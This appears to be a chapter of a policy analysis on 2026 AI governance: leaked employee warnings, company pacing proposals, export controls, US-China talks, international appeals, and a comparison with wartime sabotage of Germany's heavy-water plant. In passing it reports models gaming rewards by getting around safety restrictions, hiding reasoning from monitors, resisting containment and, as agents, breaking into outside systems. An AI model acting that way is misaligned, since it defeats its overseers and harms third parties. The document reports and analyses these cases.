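Three weeks after the election, Mills published the Axios story. In it, more than two dozen unnamed people described unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic that many employees no longer believed were safe to release. Recent advances in mathematics, science, hacking and AI research had shocked the researchers, and in internal tests the models were difficult or impossible to contain. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared management would put profit first.

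The sources gave two technical reasons why people's ability to control the models lags behind what the models can do. First, reinforcement learning makes a model more capable but also better at collecting rewards by cheating, for instance by getting around safety restrictions. Second, researchers used to monitor models by having them write out their reasoning step by step, but the most advanced models reach complex conclusions while showing less of that reasoning. One researcher warned that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

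Parts of this account don't depend on anonymous sources. Both companies had demonstrated unreleased models, Anthropic with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, and OpenAI with solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. The Hugging Face attack had already shown that containment can fail. But no outsider can check the claim that many employees no longer think the new models can be released safely.

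The companies did not dispute the central claim in the replies that Axios printed. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had already delayed the pretraining of a recent model. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.)

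Politicians reacted within a day. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) collected statements from the Democratic senators Mark Kelly, Brian Schatz and Chris Van Hollen, and from Sanders. Kelly wanted safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies. Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to leave the matter until next year. Only Sanders asked for a halt to advanced AI development. Casar wanted the public to hear from the employees directly and, as IBTimes UK reported, ranked the story with "the news from Nvidia yesterday". Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had just reinstated a chief executive who had resigned over an affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, and that news competed with the Axios report for attention.

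All of these lawmakers caucus with the Democrats, but Republicans had also paid attention to the subject. Besides Hawley's inquiry, Lau and colleagues describe a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation. It has more than two dozen members, and one of its three leaders is a Republican. The caucus plans to help assess what went wrong after AI incidents and to brief Congress, which falls far short of stopping anyone from training a model.

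### Two companies propose limits

On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan for restraining the industry, a few hours apart. Amodei's came first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he thinks it can be built safely. He wants the law to slow things down instead. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

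- Developers assess the risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They also make serious incidents public.
- Government agencies or accredited outsiders test and audit the models, and the authorities can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators work inside each company with access close to that of employees.
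- A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and regulators can extend the wait.
- Safety and security standards rise with a model's abilities, and the authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model that falls short.

Several of these would apply to models that never leave the company, which most existing rules barely cover. The most unusual is the waiting period, which is aimed at recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build their own successors with no human involvement. Amodei thinks current AI cannot do this but may be able to soon. If every generation had to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most four to six generations a year, however fast the systems worked. Anthropic has started its own trial of a 14-day wait, which would still allow 26 generations a year. Its staff can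 use the new model for safety and security research during the wait.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend). It said no incident had prompted the delay. Over recent months it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and it was moving more than 100 others.

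OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and asked other developers to promise the same. Under their plan, developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before building anything more powerful. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The limits could rise as safeguards improved.

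A limit needs a measure of capability, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If a passage has N words and the model gives the correct word at position i a probability of p(i), then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(i))

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. (Real systems count fragments of words, called tokens.) Since lower perplexity is better, a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

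Anyone with access to a model can compute its perplexity on an agreed text, and the result is harder to argue about than "superintelligence". But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at hacking or research without improving its prediction of ordinary text, and the Axios sources attributed much of the recent progress to reinforcement learning. A cap on perplexity alone might therefore miss the models that worry people most. The limit would then depend mostly on the "other tests", which developers would also have to agree on.

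### Sanders's speech of 2 December

Sanders told the Senate on 2 December that AI was a national emergency. Only the president can formally declare one, so the speech had no legal effect. Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that no vote followed and that Sanders's bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January.

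Sanders supported his case with a list of recent breakdowns in air travel, banking and email, and an outage lasting several days in a classified communications system at the National Security Agency. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* gives the list without evidence that AI caused those failures. The warnings he cited from AI scientists and executives were stronger support, although people tend to exaggerate such warnings when they repeat them. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), for example, described Amodei's six-week delay, announced two days earlier, as Anthropic "halting development of its most advanced AI models".

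The new majority will help Sanders get attention for the bill. He is due to chair a committee that can hold hearings on AI and jobs, and his allies will decide which bills get a vote. But Trump would probably veto a compulsory pause, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone is present. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, which isn't certain, it would be up to 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a milder bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would extend incident reporting and require audits of AI that helps to build AI. Lau and colleagues note that her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes.

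### Whether the leaks changed policy

The dates don't support reading the proposals of 30 November as a response to the Axios report, which had come out six days earlier. Anthropic had disclosed the training delay on 26 October, in its filings for an initial public offering. OpenAI's plan builds on an essay its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, reported on the essay the day before the leak. People in the industry had been discussing a cap on intelligence since at least early October, when Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, found it was the main topic at a conference in Berkeley. He attributed the new urgency partly to the Hugging Face attack and partly to recent blog posts from the companies.

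The leak may have persuaded one or both companies to publish that week rather than later, but nobody has produced evidence for that. Anthropic and OpenAI watch each other closely, which is enough to explain why both essays appeared on the same day.

The report changed what people in Congress said more than what they did. Schatz had demanded action before the new year, but on 2 December the ban's sponsor was still planning for January. On 1 December Van Hollen, who wanted a joint committee on AI, lost the Senate Democratic leadership race to Chuck Schumer, who had not said where he stood on the idea. Eight days is little time for a legislature to act, though, and the sources may still testify at hearings that Democrats will control.

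The Hugging Face attack had much larger effects. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training within weeks, and Hawley's inquiry followed in September. The attack had more effect because there was a victim outside the company and METR could examine the records it left, so nobody had to rely on an insider's word. It also put OpenAI at risk of further damage and lawsuits if it carried on as before. *AI 2027* put a memo expressing worry at the centre of its crisis, but in 2026 the reports of worried employees had less effect than the incidents that justified the worry.

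### The view that the alarms serve the companies

Many people don't believe the warnings, or believe that the companies profit from them. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks Altman for wishing that somebody would do something about AI's pace. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company. He argues that laboratories with armies of lawyers would end up writing the rules aimed at them and shut out everyone else. He also thinks Amodei has given no thought to who would control the officials with the power to switch an AI off.

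Tech Trenches makes a more detailed case. Anthropic began trading on the stock exchange on 19 November and announced its delay 11 days later. It had already disclosed the delay to investors in October as a business risk, but the delay was now presented as proof of responsible leadership. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company alone decides when its safety work is finished. The products that bring in money still came out on schedule. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day Amodei's essay appeared, though index funds had to buy them that day anyway. The essay also worked as an advertisement. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and other software companies fell after Amodei mentioned that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own.

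This is a reasonable argument against taking the executives at their word, but it explains less about the employees. The people who spoke to Axios accused their own managers of putting profit before safety, which seems unlikely to have been an attempt to promote the company. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time on the morning the story appeared, though one morning's trading proves little either way. It is also hard to see why OpenAI would have dismissed researchers over their contacts with an outside safety group if it regarded alarm as good publicity.

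A company's motive for giving a warning is also weak evidence of whether the warning is true. Amodei asks for rules that bind Anthropic's rivals and opposes a full stop. A company that wanted to protect its lead would do the same, but so would one that sincerely thought the danger was serious but manageable. Zvi Mowshowitz takes the danger more seriously than Amodei does, and his complaint in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* is nearly the opposite of Le Pogam's. Amodei argues that Anthropic can do more to improve other companies' safety if it leads the race, though he admits that it could still do some of this from behind and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the extra influence doesn't justify the faster pace, because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

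Some of the dispute is about facts that somebody could check: whether Anthropic had scheduled a training run for November, and whether its staff leave a new model out of capability research for 14 days. The METR researchers who have worked inside the company since October could check both and publish what they find.

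## Governments in 2026: access restrictions, talks and the search for a coalition

In *AI 2027*, a leaked memo leads European governments, India, Israel, Russia and China to demand together that the United States pause. Real governments had stronger evidence in 2026, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, but they made no such joint demand. A month before the attack, Washington had briefly cut foreigners off from two of the most capable American models, and its allies had lobbied to regain access. China dealt with Washington directly. Other governments signed appeals for testing and common standards, but none of these appeals required any project to stop.

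### The June suspension

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could be sure of complying only by switching off both models for everyone. It had released Fable to hundreds of millions of people.

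The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that involved asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it had turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. It added that thousands of hours of testing, some of it with the US and British governments, had produced no jailbreak that worked universally. If Anthropic is right, the suspicion was largely mistaken. But the government did not publish its evidence, so the only detailed account comes from the company under suspicion.

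The Commerce Department did not publish the legal basis for its order to Anthropic either. According to the legal website Lawfare, it was most likely relying on the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology as well as goods. Under their "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can impose a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. Just Security, another legal website, traced this power to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After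 Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order to Anthropic unprecedented.

The weak point in this legal theory is that a customer who asks a model a question receives an answer, not the model. The letter still required a licence for the models themselves, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog pointed out. The department might have been trying to control answers the models could give in future, but it had said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

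The government lifted the controls in stages. By 27 June it had let Anthropic restore some access to Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported. It revoked the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's (2026) timeline. The controls had lasted 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of "diversion risks" in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune reported. Outsiders cannot tell from either phrase what had changed about the models.

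In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). One department could therefore take two of the world's strongest models offline and bring them back without showing anyone outside the government why.

### Allies asked for access

Britain and the European Union lobbied for exemptions from the order, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*. Reports at the time indicated that Washington would refuse Britain's request. European and American officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme, but the Americans promised nothing. Politicians and other prominent people in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands spoke of a "wake-up call" and described frontier models as "critical infrastructure",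 according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

Just after the US government called these models a threat to national security, its closest partners responded by asking for access to them. The thin evidence helps explain this, as does the kind of danger, since a country that fears hackers using a powerful model has good reason to want the same model for its own defenders.

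Observers disagreed about what Washington intended. *Dependence Day?*, from France's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, linked the suspension to the wider American effort to contain Chinese technology, which until then had relied mainly on restricting sales of Nvidia's best chips. An article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argued that officials had a safety concern and used export control, which happens to target foreigners, because it was the only legal tool immediately available. It rejected the idea of a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The models also became unavailable in the United States, which supports the IAPP article's view.

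Whatever the motive, the allies were dependent, and they remained so after the order lapsed. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), published two days later, described an administration that was still keeping allies from the most powerful models and using access to gain influence. Many Europeans concluded that they needed their own models and data centres, so an attempt to contain one suspected danger gave other governments a reason to start more frontier projects.

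### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China had already agreed on new AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) attributes some of the concern in both capitals to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, released in April. It also quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, who wanted talks because they would show the United States the direction and weaknesses of China's AI. The chance to learn about a suspected project makes talks attractive even to officials who expect no agreement, but it also gives each side a reason to reveal very little.

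On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. President Xi Jinping visited the White House four days later. The American fact sheet, released late on 25 September, announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". It also said both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence".

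The Chinese readout differed from the American one in emphasis but did not contradict it. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026), a national security magazine, quotes the Chinese readout as saying that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and together prevent its misuse and abuse. The readout still used the term AI, and it included the principle that "AI must be kept under human control." Washington publicised new mechanisms, while Beijing presented the talks as a continuation of earlier ones and added a commitment to human control that nobody can measure.

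Neither government explained what the channel was for. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it and what each side would have to tell the other. OpenAI was slow to recognise the Hugging Face attack as the work of its own agents, and a government cannot warn its rival about an incident that the company has not yet understood. Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe an American message that a cyberattack was an accident.

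In November Bessent told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed, when they met in China, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement from the talks contained this. The understanding would be much broader than the two countries' public agreement in 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it rests on Bessent's description alone. It also does not specify what counts as involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommended.

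Both governments kept the question of slowing AI development out of their talks. Trump told leaders at the November summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good", though "we have to watch it". China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

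### Why the dialogue is not arms control

War on the Rocks classes the September agreement as a set of confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other so that neither mistakes an accident for an attack. Unlike arms control, the agreement does not limit what states may build or deploy. It also gives them no way to check on each other, which arms control usually does.

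The best-known examples date from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the Americans used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. The two governments agreed on rules for naval encounters at sea in 1972 and created permanent Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber crises. President Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. This history suggests that a modest channel can last for decades and be used for problems its founders never considered.

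A state can also easily stop complying with such an agreement. Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European example. War on the Rocks adds that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. Even so, a state that suddenly stops its usual reporting gives the others an early warning.

A hotline would help most in the case RAND's players faced, in which an AI outside anyone's control carries out attacks that look like the work of a foreign state. According to War on the Rocks, false intelligence produced by an AI almost led the United States and China into war in the spring of 2026, during American military operations against Iran.

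The magazine doubts that the two powers could go further and agree on arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, and the great powers have shown little interest in replacing it. AI has both civilian and military uses, so cheating would be hard to detect. States also don't want to reveal what their systems can do, and they won't readily give up a technology whose military value they can't yet estimate. These are serious obstacles, though draft treaties include measures meant to address two of them, secrecy and undetected cheating.

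### Appeals in New York, Paris and Bridgetown

On 21 September, as the UN General Assembly opened in New York, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards. Twenty-two leaders endorsed it at the start, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa, Spain and the European Commission (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. Australia had its own grievance because an OpenAI agent had entered a portal of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme.

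The leaders wanted developers to submit to compulsory tests before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to agree on standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their boldest proposal was for UN members to consider founding a new international body. It could write standards, help states check on one another and convene governments whenever an AI system passed certain levels of capability, which the leaders did not specify. As The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* pointed out, they did not ask for a slowdown. If "deployment" means release to customers, the tests would not cover models that developers use only internally.

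Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI the next day, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. Aguirre (2026) gives this account of the week in *Statement*, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. He found the appeals inspiring but too weak, and wanted every country to license AI development, halt work on recursive self-improvement and shut companies out of its market if they fail basic safety requirements.

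President Emmanuel Macron of France tried a format that included the companies. On 9 November he gathered about 50 participants, most of them by video link, among them the leaders of eight countries, Bessent, and executives from seven AI companies. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), they concluded the meeting with the Paris Call for AI Security, which commits its signatories to:

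- develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, including for loss of control, and publish the results that are not sensitive;
- strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents;
- open confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks to governments;
- have developers disclose known risks, admit qualified independent experts and build in ways to shut their models down;
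- clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

The whistleblower channels could most change how a dangerous project comes to light, because employees who can report to a government have less need to go to a journalist. But the French presidency's communiqué set no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026).

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed that day, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Britain, Japan and the United States took part but were not among the first signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could supervise models in different ways. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, planned to raise the subject at the G20, the group of large economies, when Britain chairs it in 2027. By 23 November Macron had the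 signatures of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, the news agency dpa-AFX reported.

Guterres gave those figures in a video message to a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, which the UN and the Barbadian government co-hosted. More than 250 people were due to attend. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes him asking states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight". He wanted shared safety measures and independent checks on advanced models, but said the aim was not to stop innovation. The hosts' closing declaration was a political appeal without firm funding, and Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his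 successor will have to get the talks started.

Most countries also lack the means to act on a warning. High-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to figures a UN envoy presented, reported in Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted protections for states in that position. She said an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank, and her government should be able to switch off any model it has bought, as a condition of sale. The switch would not protect Barbados from a model in a Californian data centre that nobody in Barbados has bought.

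### What middle powers could use

Legislators in Canada and Britain have campaigned for a coalition of middle powers, here meaning states without frontier AI developers of their own. In their Ottawa report, Cass-Beggs and da Mota argued that such states should lay the groundwork for agreements. To do more than that, the coalition would need to have something that the United States and China, or their companies, can't easily do without.

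Chips are the strongest candidate for foreign leverage over American AI. A Taiwanese company makes most of America's AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Withholding the chips or the machines would slow every frontier project, including those that no longer sell to the public. But Taiwan relies on American protection against China, and the Netherlands is also an American ally. Neither has threatened to withhold supplies to slow American AI, and the Paris commitments the Dutch government signed include no such measure.

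Governments can more easily use access to their markets as leverage. Macron argued in his Bridgetown message that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they can sell in a country, and Aguirre wants a similar rule. The European Union could hurt a company this way, but Barbados could not do so alone. The threat would have to cover all of a company's products, because banning a model that a developer keeps internal doesn't reduce its sales. It would also have to be believable, and governments that spent June asking Washington to restore their access to Fable would find it awkward to threaten to give that access up.

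States can also act through law, though more slowly. They can make developers liable for damage on their territory, require incident reports from any company that does business there, and protect employees who come forward. The Paris Call is a step toward such rules, and a company would find it harder to ignore a group of countries with matching rules than one country with strict ones. These rules would give outsiders more evidence about a project but could rarely stop it.

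### Why no coalition has formed against one project

After the incidents of 2026, a coalition had no single company to target, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted that their models broke into other organisations during tests. Stopping one company would have left its competitors running, so governments that took the danger seriously addressed their demands to the whole industry.

They also had no rule that they could accuse anyone of breaking. The 22 leaders in New York imagined governments meeting when a system crosses a defined threshold, but nobody has set that threshold. States would need one before they could say that a particular training run had gone too far.

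The companies under suspicion, meanwhile, were cooperative. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei attended Macron's meeting, and their companies signed the Paris Call. It is hard to organise governments against companies that attend talks and accept the independent checks asked of them, even if they accept the checks only in principle and keep training their models.

The leading projects are American, and most of the states that signed the appeals depend on the United States for defence, chips or the models themselves. Demanding that OpenAI stop would also have meant a dispute with the US government, whose president had told these states in person that he would accept no outside control. China was powerful enough to lead such a dispute, but it has its own frontier projects, which any precedent could threaten. It also got a direct channel to Washington, which the smaller states did not.

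All of these reasons would weaken if one project pulled far ahead or did obvious harm abroad. In *AI 2027* the allies are also angry because Washington has deceived them. In the real 2026 they knew Washington was keeping the best models from them, and most of them asked for access.

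## The German atomic bomb: a race and sabotage against a project that was behind

In the 1940s a coalition formed against German uranium research, whereas none formed against a single AI project in 2026. The wartime coalition was much easier to assemble because its members were already at war with Germany. Fearing that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, they attacked its main source of heavy water four times and built a bomb themselves. American investigators then found that Germany had never started a serious bomb programme.

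### From a published discovery to secret projects

Late in 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin, with help from their exiled colleague Lise Meitner, that neutrons can split uranium atoms. This splitting, called fission, releases energy. If it also releases enough neutrons to split more atoms, it starts a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Physicists everywhere read about the discovery within weeks. Many were frightened because it came from Germany, which still had excellent physicists and a government preparing for war.

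Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to stop his colleagues from publishing more. On 6 April 1939 he cabled Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, asking it to delay publication "in view of possible misuse in Europe", but the group published anyway (Waltham, 1998, *An Early History of Heavy Water*). That month a German official, Abraham Esau, gathered the first "Uranium Club" of scientists, and the German army took over the work when war broke out in September.

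Szilard also wanted to warn governments. He helped write a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, which Albert Einstein signed. They pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that a senior German diplomat's son worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium experiments. The evidence was thin, but Germany had in fact started a uranium research programme. Roosevelt set up a committee, whose first grant was $6,000.

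Scientists in Britain had more effect. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees from the Nazis, worked out in a few days how a bomb could be made from nearly pure uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. They had no proof that Germany was building one, but they argued that Britain should start immediately, even if it never meant to attack with the bomb, because the best defence against a German bomb would be the threat to reply with one. Their memorandum led to the MAUD Committee, which reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible and might be ready by the end of 1943. The report helped persuade the US government to make a serious effort to build one, and in August 1942 the US Army formally established the Manhattan Project.

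*How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) reports that the Manhattan Project cost $2 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its peak in mid-1944. It puts the cost of the whole German programme at about 10 million marks, which is $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar, or one five-hundredth of the American cost. Waltham counts at most 70 German scientists, only 40 of whom spent more than half their time on the reactor. Robert Furman, who ran the Manhattan Project's foreign intelligence, later said that the project "was built on fear".

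### What outsiders learned from the journals

American physicists began keeping their fission results secret in 1940. The last American article on fission published during the war came out that June. German readers could learn from it that a reactor would produce a new element, number 94. This was plutonium, which works in a bomb and can be separated from uranium chemically.

Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving with the air force near Voronezh, went to the local university library to see how foreign colleagues had responded to a discovery he had made in 1940. He found that the physicists he knew to be working on fission had all stopped publishing. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin that this silence meant the Americans and British must be working in secret, and urged him to start a Soviet project. The government started one later that year under Igor Kurchatov. Flyorov's inference was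 correct, but his letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet spies in London had already obtained the MAUD Committee's findings.

The same method led to the opposite conclusion about Germany. Popp and colleagues count some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in German journals during the war, many by the people a bomb project would have needed. Peierls went through the journals for the British and concluded that Germany had no large-scale project. Soviet scientists inferred the same because Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear theorist, had found time to publish a book on cosmic rays.

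This evidence did not slow the Manhattan Project, partly because Germany could have planted it. When a German paper published in 1944 seemed to show ignorance, Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, thought the ignorance might be feigned. Peierls could be fairly confident that most German physicists were busy with other things, but he could not rule out a small hidden group. His reassurance carried little weight because overlooking a German bomb might have lost the Allies the war.

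### Why heavy water mattered

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Slow neutrons split it best, but fission releases fast ones, so a reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Ordinary water absorbs too many, so a reactor can use heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms each carry an extra neutron and absorb very few.

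Very pure graphite also works, and the Americans used it. The Germans rejected graphite after their samples absorbed too many neutrons. Waltham writes that the physicists suspected impurities and worked out how to remove them, but that the army refused to pay for the trials. Popp and colleagues think heavy water was the right choice anyway, since German graphite was less pure than American graphite and a heavy-water reactor would be compact enough to put in a cave.

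A heavy-water reactor is not a bomb, but it makes plutonium, at about 0.75 grams a day for each megawatt of power. The Nagasaki bomb needed about 6 kg. The time to make that much is

days = 6,000 g ÷ (0.75 g × power in MW)

A 100 MW reactor would take 80 days to make enough plutonium for a bomb. The first American heavy-water reactor, which ran at only 0.3 MW on about 6,300 kg of heavy water, would have taken 73 years. Germany therefore needed tonnes of heavy water to build even a small reactor, and then a far more powerful reactor to make a bomb.

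Nearly all of the world's heavy water came from one plant, at Vemork in southern Norway. The company Norsk Hydro was already splitting huge amounts of water with electricity there to make fertiliser. Ordinary hydrogen leaves the water faster than the heavy kind, so the remaining water slowly becomes richer in heavy water. Waltham calculates that producing one litre enriched to 10% takes 2,700 litres of ordinary water and 320 megawatt-hours of electricity, and few other places had as much cheap power as Vemork.

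Germany's orders for heavy water revealed its atomic project. Early in 1940 the chemical company IG Farben asked for 100 kg a month from Norsk Hydro, whose Norwegian plant could make about 10. French military intelligence noticed, and in March Norsk Hydro agreed to lend France its entire stock of 185 kg, which was all the heavy water there was. A French officer got it out by air, and nobody died. A month later Germany invaded Norway and took the plant.

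Heavy water production had reached 100 kg a month by early 1942, according to Hydro's *1943*, an account on the company's website. The Germans estimated that one reactor needed four to five tonnes, which would take 40 to 50 months to produce at that rate. An improved process eventually raised output to 180 kg a month, but producing enough for one reactor would still have taken about two years.

### The attacks on Vemork

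In 1941 the British learned of the rising output from the Norwegian resistance. Their source was Leif Tronstad, a chemist who had helped design the plant. He later fled to Britain and helped plan the plant's sabotage.

| Attack | Deaths | Heavy water destroyed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glider raid, 19 November 1942 | 41 | None | None |
| Commando raid, 27–28 February 1943 | None | About 500 kg | Two to six months without production |
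| Air raid, 16 November 1943 | 22 civilians | Little | Germany gave up production at Vemork |
| Sinking of the ferry, 20 February 1944 | 18 | About 500 kg, mostly very diluted | Germany lost its last Norwegian supply |

In the first attack, two gliders carrying British troops crashed in bad weather far from the plant, and so did one of the bombers towing them. The Gestapo executed the survivors. The attack destroyed no heavy water, and the Germans found a map marking Vemork as the target. They put mines, floodlights and more guards around the plant, which made the next attack harder.

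Three months later nine Norwegian commandos climbed out of a gorge that the guards had thought impassable, entered the basement and blew up the cells that concentrated the heavy water. They wore British uniforms so that the Germans would blame Britain and spare the local people, and none of them was caught or killed. The plant was running again by May, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Operation Gunnerside* (2017), while Hydro says it restarted within six months. The 500 kg lost in the raid was about five months' output. With the time needed for repairs, the raid probably set back Germany's stock by seven months to a year.

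General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, wanted the plant bombed. Tronstad had warned against this because a hit on the ammonia tanks could kill many people in the town, and because layers of concrete protected the heavy-water cells. About 140 American bombers dropped more than 700 bombs, and at least 600 missed the plant. Hydro describes the plant as totally destroyed, but Waltham and the museum agree that the heavy-water equipment suffered little damage. The raid worked only because it persuaded the Germans that the bombers would come back.

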